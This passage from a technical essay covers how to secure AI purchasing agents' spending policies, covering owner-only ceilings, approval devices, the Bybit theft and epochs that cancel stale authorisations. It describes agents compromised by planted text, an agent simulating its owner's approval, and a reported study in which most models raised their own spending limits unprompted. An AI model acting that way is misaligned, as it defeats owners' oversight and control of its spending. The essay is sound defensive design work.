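A compromised agent can cause an outage without any power over the policy, just by not ordering. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not the owner asked agents to remember their conversations and sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After ten emails, the owner's mail server stopped working, and the agent hadn't told the owner about the growing storage burden. If a compromised agent can also tighten the policy, the damage can outlast the attack. A firm can replace the agent in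 minutes, but if the cap is still zero, the new agent can't buy anything.

The worst case is an agent that locks out its owner. Removing the owner's right to change the policy permits no new purchases, so a careless check might accept it as a tightening. The agent should therefore be able to restrict only what its own session key can do, never the owner's powers, the list of people who can change the policy or the means of replacing the agent. Morpho's Sentinels work under a similar limit. *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App* says they can't change roles or delays, or transfer ownership.

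### Keeping a restriction from becoming an outage

An owner can set a floor, a small set of permitted actions that only she can remove. If F is the floor, the enforcement point accepts a tightening from anyone else only if F ⊆ A(P′). The purchasing agent's floor might let it message the owner, cancel an order and spend up to $50 a day with supplier A on essentials. An attacker who takes over the agent keeps these permissions until the owner intervenes, so the floor should include only actions whose misuse she could tolerate. Morpho's vaults have no such floor for lending, because a Sentinel can set every cap to zero.

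Restrictions can also expire automatically. The enforcement point stores the agent's restriction as an extra rule that lasts, say, an hour, and leaves the owner's policy unchanged. When the rule expires, the agent regains only the permissions the owner had already signed for. A compromised agent could keep renewing the restriction, so there should be a limit on how often it can. An attacker could also wait for the restriction to end, so the owner needs to be told about the restriction immediately. Restrictions that the owner or the fraud monitor imposes on evidence of an attack should last until someone has investigated.

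The agent shouldn't be able to lift its own restriction early. Recording who wrote each rule helps with a fraud monitor but not here, because the agent that wrote a rule may have been manipulated by planted text by the time it asks to remove that rule. Landlock handles this well. A program can restrict itself but can't undo the restriction, and the owner recovers by starting a new process.

Finally, the owner needs a way to recover that doesn't depend on the agent or the monitor. In Morpho's vaults, the Owner can replace a compromised Sentinel immediately, but the Curator then has to wait to raise the caps again. On the vault with three-day delays, a Sentinel who zeroed every cap could therefore stop new lending for at least three days. Morpho rates the impact of a compromised Sentinel as "Minimal", which is fair if the main concern is theft, but a firm that buys supplies every day might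 consider the impact more serious. Such a firm could waive the delay when the owner signs to restore the limits that applied just before the restriction, since a thief with her key would gain nothing beyond what she had previously allowed.

### A fixed ceiling with room underneath

If permissions can only shrink between the owner's signatures, she has to approve them again after every false alarm. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose letting the agent's authority rise and fall beneath a ceiling that only the owner can replace.

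Call the set of actions under the ceiling U. Whenever the system proposes a policy, the enforcement point applies

A(P_new) = A(P_proposed) ∩ U,

so nothing outside U can become permitted. Reductions are always allowed. An increase needs evidence of a kind that the owner specified when she set the ceiling, and so does a mixed change. For example, she might set a ceiling of $500 a day for A, B and C but start the agent at $100, rising to $500 after ten orders without a complaint.

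This does not limit an attacker to $100. A compromised agent can place ten small orders for pens, wait for them to arrive without complaint and get the full $500. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the owner's only guarantee is the ceiling. To guarantee a lower limit, she has to require something the agent can't produce, such as the warehouse manager's signature on each delivery, an outside audit or the arrival of a set date. The same applies to schemes that give agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. If an agent can reach the top level through its own conduct, the owner should assume that a compromised agent will reach it.

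A lower starting point still reduces the harm from honest mistakes. But as good evidence accumulates, the agent's authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang therefore suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. Removing them doesn't improve the worst case either, because the agent can earn them back.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) deliberately makes authority slow to regain. A restriction erases an agent's accumulated trust, and the agent then needs a set number of consecutive good observations to regain authority. Because the restriction rule reacts to sharp drops in trust, it can miss a gradual decline. The paper suggests also triggering a restriction when trust falls below a fixed level, but doesn't test this.

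In Zhang and Zhang's proposal, the owner also lists which changes to the agent leave her permission in force. A switch to another model, a new tool or a move from comparing prices to placing orders can suspend the permission if it isn't on her list, even when every requested action is still under the ceiling. The idea hasn't been tested in practice, though Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often harmless changes would suspend an agent and how often users would have to authorise it again.

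Shi and colleagues' software has fixed policies that act as something close to a ceiling, because they take priority over the policies a language model writes for each task. They state that the combined policy never permits more than the fixed one. As they describe the procedure, though, this holds only for actions that the fixed policy explicitly forbids. If the fixed policy has no rule about an action, the task policy applies and may allow it. If the fixed policy explicitly allows payments to C, the software never checks the task policy for them, so tightening the task policy later has no effect on those payments. An owner who wants a ceiling from this software should write the fixed policy as a list of forbidden actions and leave permissions to the task policies.

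The choice between a ceiling and a tightening-only rule depends on why the limits fell. Suppose the fraud monitor cuts the purchasing agent's limit from $500 a day to $100. Under a tightening-only rule, an attacker can then spend at most $100 a day until the owner signs again. Under a fixed ceiling, an attacker may still be able to spend $500 a day, because the agent might earn back its old limit. The ceiling works better for routine changes, such as a lower budget in quiet weeks, since asking the owner to approve every return to normal would teach her to approve without reading. When there are signs of an attack, the monitor should be able to lower the ceiling, which only the owner can then raise.

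## How can the owner's approval be kept out of the agent's reach?

These rules all assume that the owner wants any change signed with her key. If she keeps her owner key on the laptop where the purchasing agent runs, the agent can use both that key and its own, so separating them gives no protection.

The agent may not need the owner key, because many services accept more convenient substitutes. If a service confirms changes by email, an agent that controls the owner's mailbox can approve them. If the owner stays logged in, the service can't tell her clicks from those of an agent that controls her browser. If the recovery process lets anyone who can read her text messages register a new key, an agent that can read them can register its own. Owners often give agents this kind of access on purpose, because an assistant that can read email and use a browser is more useful.

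Attackers can get around a strong login by stealing a session token, which shows that a user has already logged in. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that in February 2025 attackers stole session tokens from a developer at Safe, which makes software for shared cryptocurrency wallets. They used the tokens to get into Safe's Amazon cloud account without passing its multi-factor checks.

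An agent may use such a route without any attacker prompting it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that when the agent could reach the approval channel, nine of ten models raised their own spending limit in at least one run with no attacker present. Circle, which provides the wallet they tested, has since changed its guidance to warn owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. The same caution applies to any limit the owner changes by logging in, including those in Coinbase's Agent Controls.

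### Why the agent's computer can't carry the proof

Warnings help, but they leave the owner responsible for closing every route. In one common arrangement, the owner can communicate with the service that enforces the policy only through a computer that the agent fully controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval procedure can be secure in this arrangement.

The researchers require a procedure to have two properties. It is complete if the service accepts a change whenever the owner approves it and nobody interferes. It is approval-binding if the service accepts a change only when the owner has seen a request for that exact change and approved it. In this arrangement, no complete procedure is approval-binding.

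1. The procedure tells the owner how to respond to each message, for example by copying a code into a box. She starts with no secret that she shares with the service, so her replies depend only on the messages she has received and on whether she agrees.
2. The agent runs a program that follows the same instructions, in effect a simulated owner. It passes the service's messages to this program and never shows them to the real owner.
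3. The agent proposes raising the cap to $50,000 and has the simulated owner agree.
4. The service receives exactly the messages that a real, willing owner would have sent.
5. Because the procedure is complete, the service has to accept them. The real owner never saw the request, so the procedure is not approval-binding.

Longer codes and extra confirmation screens don't help, because the agent can simulate those too. The proof would hold even if the owner could do cryptography in her head.

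An owner who already shares a password with the service falls outside the proof's assumptions, but the password protects her only until she first types it on that computer, when the agent learns it. A one-time code has a similar weakness, because the agent can hold back the change she wanted and attach her code to a different change.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent fully controls the computer. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions often work, but consider them a weak foundation, partly because agents have escaped from sandboxes by exploiting misconfigurations. For an owner who trusts her sandbox, the theorem describes what happens if the sandbox fails.

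### What a separate device has to provide

To keep approval out of the agent's reach, the owner needs a device that the agent doesn't control. The device also needs suitable connections to the owner and to the service.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure procedure exists exactly when the device's connections to the owner and to the service both work. The connection to the owner works if the device can show her something the agent can't read, or if she can enter something on the device that the agent can't forge. The connection to the service works if the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or if the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

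Suppose the owner wants to raise the cap from $500 to $600. If the device has its own keypad, she can type the new cap there. The device signs what she typed, so the message can safely travel through the agent's computer.

If the device has only a private screen, it can show the owner the change next to a random code. She types both into the computer, which passes them back to the device, and the device signs only if the code belongs to that change. If the agent had asked for $50,000, she would have seen that figure beside the code and typed nothing. The proof assumes that the agent can't guess the code, so a real device would have to limit the number of guesses.

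The service needs the device's public key to verify the owner's approvals. When the owner registers the device through the agent's computer, the agent could replace that key with the public key from a pair it generated itself. The service would then accept the agent's approvals and reject the owner's. To prevent this, the service needs proof that the device generated the key, usually a certificate it can trace to the manufacturer. The agent can't obtain such a certificate for a key it made in software.

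The certificate doesn't show whose device it is, so an attacker could register a genuine phone of his own. Breckenridge and colleagues assume a link between device and person, and suggest establishing it by registering the device before the agent gets control of the computer, or by having the device collect biometric data that the service can check. An owner who registers from a clean computer could probably do without the certificate, since the agent has no chance to swap the key. Much the same applies to the owner of a wallet contract who records her hardware wallet's address as the owner and confirms the record on another machine.

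The service may also want to know whether the key can leave the device. If the owner can copy the key, approvals are secure only as long as she doesn't share it. This is called weak I-HITL (for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"). In the strong version, she can't copy the key, so she can't hand her approvals to the agent to save time, or approve a change and later blame the agent. A firm might want the strong version for an employee who approves budgets. The strong version also protects an honest owner whom an agent might talk into revealing a secret.

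A secure device does not guarantee delivery, because the agent's computer can still drop messages. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the application's designer to deal with the consequences. If the owner signs an increase to $600 on Monday and a return to $500 on Friday, a compromised computer could deliver Monday's change and discard Friday's, leaving the $600 in place. She can avoid this by giving the increase an end date, and she should also have a way to freeze the agent from a different machine.

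### Authenticator apps, hardware wallets and phones

Most of the devices people use for logging in fail at least one condition. The table follows the classification by Breckenridge and colleagues.

| Device | Screen shows the change, and the agent can't fake it | Input that software can't fake | Proof that the device generated the key | Key can't be copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | Not secure |
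| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | Not secure |
| Security key with no screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not secure |
| Push-approval app (Duo, with fingerprint check) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not secure |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key derived from a recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Ledger hardware wallet, purpose-built approval app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
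| Wultra Talisman, a token with its own screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Phone running Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

An authenticator app computes its codes from the time or a counter and a secret it shares with the service. The code approves whatever request it is sent with, and the app never shows the owner that request. A security key such as a YubiKey protects its key much better, and software can't press its button. But it has no screen, so the owner has to trust the computer to show her correctly what she is approving.

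Push-approval apps come closer. Duo can send the owner's phone a description of any action, not only a login, and ask for a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues couldn't inspect the app's code, so they assumed that its screen and fingerprint check met their requirements. Duo still fails because it tells the service only whether the owner allowed or denied the request, which doesn't prove that a genuine phone holds the key. Recent Android versions seem to send Duo a certificate for the key, and a service that trusted Duo to check it and enforce the rest of the configuration would have stronger assurance that the approval was genuine.

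The Ledger results describe what the hardware could do, but the apps Ledger currently ships don't provide this kind of approval, so someone would have to write an app that does. Wultra's token already works this way, but banks and companies issue it to their own customers. A firm that wants to protect a purchasing agent's limits can't simply buy either product and start using it.

### Countersign

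Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, a prototype that uses an ordinary phone to keep the owner's approval out of the agent's reach. When the owner registers, the service sends a random challenge, and the phone generates a key pair inside its secure hardware. The phone returns the public key with evidence, traceable to Google or Apple, that the private key is in secure hardware and that an unmodified copy of the Countersign app created the pair.

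To raise the cap, the service sends the proposed change to the app, which displays it as text. The owner reads it and approves it with her fingerprint or face. The phone then signs exactly the text on the screen, and the service checks the signature before changing the cap.

The biometric check identifies the owner and also prevents an agent from giving approval itself. Phones let some apps read the screen and tap for the user, which helps people with disabilities and also lets phone agents operate other apps. An agent could tap an "approve" button this way, but it can't supply a fingerprint, because the sensor reports directly to the secure hardware. On Android, Countersign also stops other apps from drawing over its approval screen, while iOS never lets one app draw over another.

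The prototype depends on the phone's operating system being uncompromised. The secure hardware confirms that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. On Android, the service asks for fresh evidence of the phone's integrity with every approval, though this check would miss an attack that began after the phone last started up. On an iPhone, the service receives evidence only at registration, which doesn't show whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions. Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, in which isolated hardware drew the prompt and signed it. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

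The core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app, so development effort is a weak excuse for services that still approve policy changes by email. The research proves properties of an idealised protocol and shows that phones can run it, but doesn't study how people use it. If the owner runs a personal agent on the same phone, she also relies on the operating system to keep the agent away from the approval screen, which is a reason to use a separate phone for a large budget.

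### Recovery when the owner loses her device

Owners sometimes lose the phones that hold their keys, and anyone who can register a replacement key gets all of the owner's powers. Key recovery therefore needs at least as much protection as the biggest relaxation of limits that the policy allows.

Services often protect account recovery less well than the usual approval process. Push-approval apps commonly fall back on text messages, backups or secrets that the user can export. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this acceptable for logging in, where account recovery matters a lot, but say that it compromises approvals. An attacker who can read the owner's messages can select "I lost my phone" and use the message that follows to bypass the fingerprint check.

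Countersign has no recovery process yet for an owner who loses her device. Because she can't copy her key, she would have to go through something like registration again, either to restore an encrypted copy or to create a new key, and prove who she is without the device that used to prove it. The simplest solution is to register a second device at the start and lock it away. She could also prove her identity in person, at a bank branch for example. If neither is possible, the service could impose a delay before a new key takes effect, like those on Morpho's vaults, and notify every address and device it has for her, so that she can cancel a request she didn't make.

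With a hardware wallet's recovery phrase, the owner doesn't have to depend on the service, but anyone who has the phrase has the key. She should write it on paper and enter it only on another hardware wallet. Typing it into the agent's computer or putting it in the configuration file of TON's agent software would undo the separation.

### Valid signatures on a misrepresented change

An owner can sign the wrong thing even when the agent can't reach the owner's key. Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept customers' ether in a wallet contract that was managed through Safe's website and required three signatures for a transfer. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's accounts, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Their signatures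 gave thieves control of the wallet.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit (2025) said its forensic review found that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers into approving a malicious transaction". DL News reports that the security firms Sygnia and Verichains reached the same conclusions.

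*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the deception from the altered code on Safe's website. When a Bybit executive approved the transfer, the page sent a different transaction to his wallet for signing. It then put the original transfer back, next to the signature he had given. The next signer therefore probably saw the same harmless transfer.

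The executives believed they were signing a payment, but the transaction was a delegatecall that would give the attackers' code access to the wallet's storage. The signatures were valid for this transaction, so the contract carried it out. The code then replaced the address of the program that controlled the wallet with the address of the attackers' own program, which let them take everything in the wallet.

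The owner of a purchasing agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a compromised laptop shows her "raise the cap to $600" but sends her wallet a request to add recipient X, and she signs it, her signature will be genuine and the enforcement point will have no basis for rejecting the request.

### Readable summaries and independent screens

Bybit's signers had one more chance to notice the false transaction, because each wallet asks for confirmation before signing. Rivas and colleagues recreated these prompts and found that those for the genuine and false transactions differed slightly, but both consisted largely of data no person could read. The most important difference was a field that showed 1 instead of 0 for the false transaction. That might not have alarmed anyone, since Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field the month before.

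The wallets could display structured messages but couldn't interpret an instruction nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues argue that a contract built only for the transfers Bybit needed would have allowed readable prompts and might have prevented the theft. This approach suits a purchasing agent's policy well because there are few kinds of change to approve. The approval device can show a fixed sentence for each, such as "Raise the daily cap from $500 to $600 until 31 March" or "Allow payments to a new recipient, X".

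The owner's device has to use the data it signs to generate the description that the owner reads. World, a company whose app lets users prove they are human, offers a package for approving agents' actions. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the app displayed a description the agent had written, and that nothing tied this description to the approval. An agent could then describe a request for a higher cap as a routine renewal. If the device shows the agent's reasons, it should label them as the agent's.

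Countersign signs the displayed text, so what is signed always matches what is on the screen. The service then has to translate that text into exactly one policy change. For changes that affect several rules at once, the device could show an example from a policy comparison tool, such as "The agent could now pay $500 to X", which is easier to judge than two versions of a policy file.

An independent screen protects the owner even when her laptop is fully compromised, provided that the screen shows what the change would do and she reads it. Rivas and colleagues photographed the false Bybit transaction on a hardware wallet that supports structured messages, and the screen showed the fields that could have revealed the deception. Some other models can't display such messages and ask the user to sign blind. Their analysis shows what a careful signer could have checked, but it doesn't measure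 how often people check.

### Several signers

Three people had to approve Bybit's transfer, and all three did. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if an attacker can deceive the signers.

Extra signers help less in catching false changes when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three people would miss a false change one time in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if they all read the same false description on the same website, what fools one is likely to fool the others, and the chance that all three sign is much closer to one in ten. Extra signers still make it harder for a thief to steal enough keys, or for a single dishonest employee to approve a change.

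The firm should give the second signer a different device and a different source of information to get more from the second signature. One signer might approve from the policy software while the other decodes the raw request on a separate machine. In AAM/5C, where two people must sign any loosening, the Policy Auditor would not rely on the screen the Intent Architect used.

One of the checks can be automatic. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares transactions with predefined rules. At Bybit, such a service could have rejected any delegatecall to an unfamiliar contract, however harmless it looked on the website. Safe now rejects proposals whose signatures don't match their contents. That closes one gap the attack exploited, but an attacker who controls the website could still show signers a false description.

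### Approval fatigue

People who have approved many harmless requests may stop reading new ones, a problem known as approval fatigue. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude it from their security definition and note that a signed approval is not evidence that the signer paid due attention. Rivas and colleagues say that in the Bybit theft, executives signed without carefully checking the contents, and they advise designers to expect this. The theft is limited evidence of fatigue, though, because the prompts were so hard to read that an alert signer might have approved them too.

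A compromised agent can exploit even a small error rate in the owner's decisions by asking repeatedly. If she wrongly approves one bad request in a hundred, and each decision is independent, the chance that she approves at least one of a hundred bad requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The enforcement point should therefore limit how often the agent can ask for a looser policy, and block it from repeating a request she has refused. Under a stricter rule, only the owner can start a policy change, so any request she didn't expect is a warning.

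The owner will read requests more carefully if there are fewer of them, which is another reason not to require her approval for changes that tighten the agent's limits or for routine changes under a fixed ceiling. For other changes, the device could make her type the new cap or the recipient's name instead of pressing a button. That takes a few seconds longer, but she can't do it without knowing what she is agreeing to.

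## What happens to permissions already issued when the policy changes?

A policy change applies to requests that reach the enforcement point afterwards. It may not affect an outstanding authorisation, which is a signed permission or approved request that the agent has obtained but not yet used. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes this risk in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications. In its example, which Shajari recounts, a procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the purchase goes through on the earlier authorisation.

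The purchasing agent can also hold unused authorisations when its policy changes, because it gets each payment authorised when it places the order but its suppliers charge on dispatch. One morning, it has a cap of $500 a day, has spent nothing yet, and holds unused authorisations for $80 to supplier A, $150 to B and $200 to C. Each lasts a week and carries the current policy epoch, 7. The epoch is a counter that rises when the agent's authority changes. At noon the owner lowers the cap to $100 a day and allows only supplier A, which raises the epoch to 8.

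How much of the $430 the agent can still spend depends on what the enforcement point does with old authorisations.

| Rule | Agent can spend after the cut | Old authorisations that work again if the old limits return |
|---|---|---|
| Honour old authorisations | $430 | None needs reviving, because all stayed valid |
| Recheck them against the current policy | $80, to A | $150 to B and $200 to C |
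| Require the current epoch | Nothing until the agent gets new authorisations | None |

If the enforcement point honours old authorisations, the agent can spend more than four times the new cap, mostly with suppliers the owner has just removed. Rechecking them against the new policy looks better. The $80 payment to A complies, and the other two fail because B and C are no longer on the list.

Rechecking can let an unwanted order through when the owner restores the old limits. She may have cut them because planted text had led the agent to order $200 of useless toner from C. The next morning, after cleaning up the agent, she restores the $500 cap and all three suppliers. The toner authorisation is still within its week and complies with the policy again, so anyone who kept a copy can use it. She wanted the agent to be able to buy from C, but she never approved that order. An enforcement point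 that requires the current epoch would still reject the authorisation, because it is marked epoch 7 and the restored policy is epoch 9.

A system may follow one of these rules even if nobody chose it. A wallet contract usually rechecks, because it compares each signed request with the policy it holds when the request arrives. A service that approves payments in advance and leaves another program to make them usually honours old approvals, unless someone has programmed it to recheck them.

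### How an epoch cancels old authorisations

An epoch scheme for approvals issued in advance works like this.

1. When the service approves a payment, it writes the current epoch into the authorisation beside the agent, recipient, amount, end date and one-time number. It then signs the whole record so that nobody can alter it.
2. When authority changes, the service stores the new limits and the new epoch in a single step.
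3. When the agent uses an authorisation, the enforcement point compares its epoch with the current one and refuses the payment if they differ.
4. If the agent still wants to pay, it asks again. The service checks the request from scratch and issues a new authorisation, and never just changes the number on the old one.

The service has to change the limits and the epoch together. If it raised the epoch first, it could still approve $200 to C under the old limits and mark the approval with epoch 8. That approval would remain valid after the limits changed.

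Shajari built a prototype of such a scheme, called ACCA, for an agent that trades shares. In one test, the agent got authorisation for an order under epoch 1. The software then reduced the agent's authority, which raised the epoch to 2, and the agent presented its old authorisation. The gateway rejected it without calling the simulated broker. In a control run, an irrelevant change didn't change the epoch, and the order went through. These results show that the mechanism works in a small program under its author's own tests, but they don't cover an order waiting in a queue or an outside broker with its own timing.

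Ordinary spending shouldn't raise the epoch, or paying A would cancel the authorisations for B and C. The epoch check therefore can't enforce the daily cap. Either the service must reserve the money when it issues an authorisation, or the enforcement point must recheck the day's total at payment. Once a new epoch has cancelled an authorisation, the service can release the reserved money, as long as no other route will accept the old approval.

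Replacing the session key should raise the epoch even if the limits stay the same. Otherwise, a thief who obtained approvals with the stolen key could keep using them after the owner cancelled the key.

When an agent signs its own requests, it also writes the policy epoch in them. A compromised agent can write the current epoch on a request that violates the current policy. The epoch therefore shows only which policy the agent claims to be acting under, and the enforcement point still has to check the request against the current policy.

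### Policy hashes, bulk cancellation and short-lived keys

Instead of using a counter, ERC-8196 (Cronian and Johnson) requires the agent's signature to cover the policy hash, a nonce and an end date, so a request the agent signed under the $500 policy can't pass as one under the $100 policy. The owner still has to revoke the old policy when she lowers the limit, or the agent can spend the whole $430.

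If an owner lowers the limits and later restores them, unused requests from before the cut could work again. That depends on how the developer computes the hash, which the standard doesn't specify. If the hash covers only the limits, addresses and dates, registering exactly the same policy again produces the same hash. New dates would change it, but an owner shouldn't have to rely on that. The standard requires every policy to have a unique identifier, so a developer can prevent the problem by creating a new identifier at each registration and including it in the hash.

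The end date in each signature gives less protection than it seems to. The wallet needs that date to verify the signature, but its execute function doesn't receive it as an input. The simplest solution for a developer is to use the policy's end date, which leaves an unused request valid for as long as the policy is.

Seaport, the software behind the digital collectibles marketplace OpenSea, uses a counter for bulk cancellation. Every offer a seller signs includes the current value of her counter, and Seaport accepts the offer only while the counter still has that value. She can cancel all her open offers by raising the counter once, without identifying each one. Recent versions raise it by an unpredictable amount, so nobody can trick her into signing an offer in advance with the counter's next value.

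If the purchasing agent's owner suspects that someone has copied the agent's stored authorisations, she could use a similar control to cancel them all without changing the limits. If the thief may also have the session key, she should replace that key first, because he could otherwise request new authorisations straight away.

Another approach is to give the agent a new key for each mandate. Cobo's *Pacts*, the documentation for a digital wallet that agents can use, describes how an agent proposes a task, a plan, a set of limits and the conditions under which the task counts as finished. If the owner approves this "pact", the agent receives an API key that works only within those limits and on that wallet. The key stops working as soon as the pact is completed or expires, or the owner revokes it. For example, a pact can end after a fixed number of transactions or after the agent spends a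 set amount.

An agent with such a key can't use leftover permission from a finished task, so the owner doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. To make the noon cut, the owner revokes the pact and approves another, which comes with a new key. This protection begins only when the owner pairs the wallet with Cobo's app. Until then, the agent counts as the wallet's owner and its pacts go through automatically. Cancelling a key stops new calls to the service, but it may not stop a transfer that the service has already accepted and is about to send.

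### Which changes should raise the epoch?

In ACCA, the epoch rises if and only if the agent's authority changes. Lowering a cap, raising a cap and replacing one supplier with another each produce a new epoch. A change in authority raises the epoch even if nobody edited the policy file, and an edit that leaves the authority unchanged does not raise it.

Shajari describes a trading order that is approved under epoch 41 and then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, new evidence about the agent lowers its trading limit and creates epoch 42, although nobody has edited the policy. A system that checked only for policy edits would let the order through. The purchasing agent's owner faces the same problem if her policy refers to a separate directory of approved suppliers. Removing supplier C from the directory changes what the agent may do, so it must also raise the epoch. By contrast, Shajari's prototype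 ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme, and an earlier authorisation stayed valid.

Some changes affect one action without changing the agent's general authority. In Shajari's example, an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a particular $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance department. If compliance grants the clearance but withdraws it while the order is waiting, that order shouldn't go ahead, though the agent can still place other orders of up to $10,000.

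For such cases, Shajari proposes a second number, the authorisation-basis version. It rises when a fact supporting an approval changes in a way that requires a recheck, while the epoch stays the same. Only authorisations that depend on such a fact need to carry the number. When the $8,000 order reaches the enforcement point, its basis version is out of date, so it needs complete approval again, while orders that never needed clearance can proceed as before.

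The same distinction would help the purchasing agent if a manager had to approve any order above $100. If she withdrew her approval of the $150 order from B, a new epoch would needlessly cancel the authorisations for A and C as well. A new basis version would affect only orders that needed her approval. These include the $200 order from C, which would also need a recheck unless each order had its own version. Shajari has not yet built or tested this part of the design.

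### Agents working from an outdated policy

In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what teams of language-model agents do when the policy changes while they work. Teams of two, four or eight agents passed information along and proposed an action, such as sending a record to a named destination. The policy then either forbade an action it had allowed or allowed one it had forbidden. The researchers tested each way of handling the change on 240 cases. In 120 of them, the current policy allowed the action and the task required it.

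| Handling of the policy | Forbidden actions carried out, in 240 cases | Required actions carried out, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the stored copy of the old policy | 120 | 0 |
| Read the current policy before proposing | 1 | 120 |
| Read the current policy, then check the proposal's version | 0 | 83 |

The stored copy's result follows almost entirely from the design, because reversing the policy makes the old copy wrong every time. The comparison between the other two is more informative. The version check stopped one forbidden action but blocked 37 that were allowed and necessary.

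To pass the check, a proposal had to correctly identify the action, the policy version and the chain of messages it came from. Only 170 of the 240 proposals did. Since agents that had read the current policy chose the right action nearly every time, most of the blocked proposals probably had faulty records rather than faulty decisions. A development test in the same study supports this explanation. Records of where information came from were complete in 69% of cases when models wrote them, and in all cases when ordinary software did. The purchasing agent's software should therefore write the epoch into each request instead of asking the model to copy it.

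In a second set of cases, the agents submitted proposals they had prepared under the old policy. The version check stopped every forbidden action, but also all 120 required ones. Zhang and colleagues then showed the agents what was wrong and gave them one chance to correct the proposal, but none of the corrected proposals passed. Agents that read the current policy and started again completed all 120 required actions.

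The scenarios were constructed, the policy only switched between yes and no, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may repair their proposals more reliably. Even so, the results favour having the software discard a refused request and ask the agent to prepare a new one from the current policy. An epoch check without that step would protect the money, but the order for printer paper would not be completed.

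### A change between the check and the payment

The owner's cut can arrive after the enforcement point has checked the epoch but before the money moves. Suppose the cut arrives at noon. If the gateway checks the $200 payment to C one second before noon and contacts the bank one second after, the agent makes a payment that the current policy forbids, and the log shows a successful check.

How well the owner can guard against this depends on who controls the final step. A gateway that checks only when the request arrives gives the weakest protection, since the payment may then sit in a queue for hours. Checking again immediately before contacting the bank shortens the gap but can't close it, because that requires comparing the epochs and making the payment in one indivisible operation. A firm can do this for a budget in its own database, where a single transaction can confirm that the epoch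 is still 7 and deduct the money, or do neither. With an outside bank, the bank would have to compare the epoch with the current one when it accepts the payment, and few owners can expect that.

A wallet contract has an advantage here because it can read the epoch and send the money in one transaction. But under ERC-4337 the account has to check the epoch again during execution, for the same reason it has to recheck an emergency stop.

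On a public blockchain, an attacker can also race the owner. The owner's cut to the spending limit is usually visible to others before it takes effect, and an attacker who notices it can offer a higher fee to get the $200 payment in first. The contract correctly processes both in the order they arrive. Sending the change through a private relay makes this attack harder.

The owner also needs to know how late she can stop a payment. Shajari points out that a payment passes several boundaries. The firm's software creates a payment instruction and releases it to the program that connects to the bank. The bank then accepts the instruction, and the amount appears in a ledger. A new epoch can stop the payment at any boundary where something checks the epoch. Once the bank has irrevocably accepted the instruction, the owner can ask for a refund but cannot prevent the payment.

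### Enforcement points that learn of the change late

A firm may have several gateways so that the agent can still pay when one fails. If one loses its connection just before noon, it still has epoch 7 and the old limits. It accepts the $430 in old authorisations and can approve another $70 to reach the old cap. Another gateway has received the change and allows $100 to A. Unless the two gateways share a running total, the agent can spend $600 that day under a policy that allows $100.

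In ACCA, an enforcement point may use a stored copy of the epoch for only a limited time. If it can't confirm the current value by then, it refuses the action or asks for a complete new approval online. Shajari notes that this doesn't guarantee that the gateway always acts on the current policy. With a 60-second limit, the agent could use old authorisations for up to a minute, which is much longer than software needs to spend $500.

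A shorter limit therefore reduces the chance of a loss more than the size of the loss. To reduce the size, the owner can divide the day's budget between the gateways in advance. If the backup gateway may approve only $50 a day, an attacker who catches it out of date gets at most $50, but the agent can also spend only $50 a day when the main gateway fails. For larger payments, the gateway could always request the current epoch and refuse if it gets no reply.

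Reissuing an authorisation can lead to paying twice. After the cut, the agent asks the up-to-date gateway for a new authorisation to pay A $80 and uses it. If it then presents the old one to the gateway that missed the change, A receives $160 for one order. Checking signatures and one-time numbers won't reveal the duplicate, because both signatures are valid and the one-time numbers differ. The service should put the same order number on both authorisations, and the gateways should share a record of the orders they have paid.

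Separate counters can also drift apart. Suppose the bank gateway is at epoch 8 after many small changes, while the wallet contract has counted only three changes and is at epoch 3. If both accept signatures from the same service, an authorisation the gateway has already cancelled might become valid at the wallet when the wallet's counter reaches the authorisation's epoch number. Every authorisation should therefore name the enforcement point it is for, or all enforcement points should take their epochs from one source.

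Epochs also don't protect against a change that nobody has reported. If criminals take over C's bank account at nine and the owner hears about it at noon, every check in between correctly shows that epoch 7 is current. Shajari acknowledges that ACCA protects against such changes only after its monitoring detects them, and his tests didn't measure how long detection takes.

### Token allowances that survive the cut

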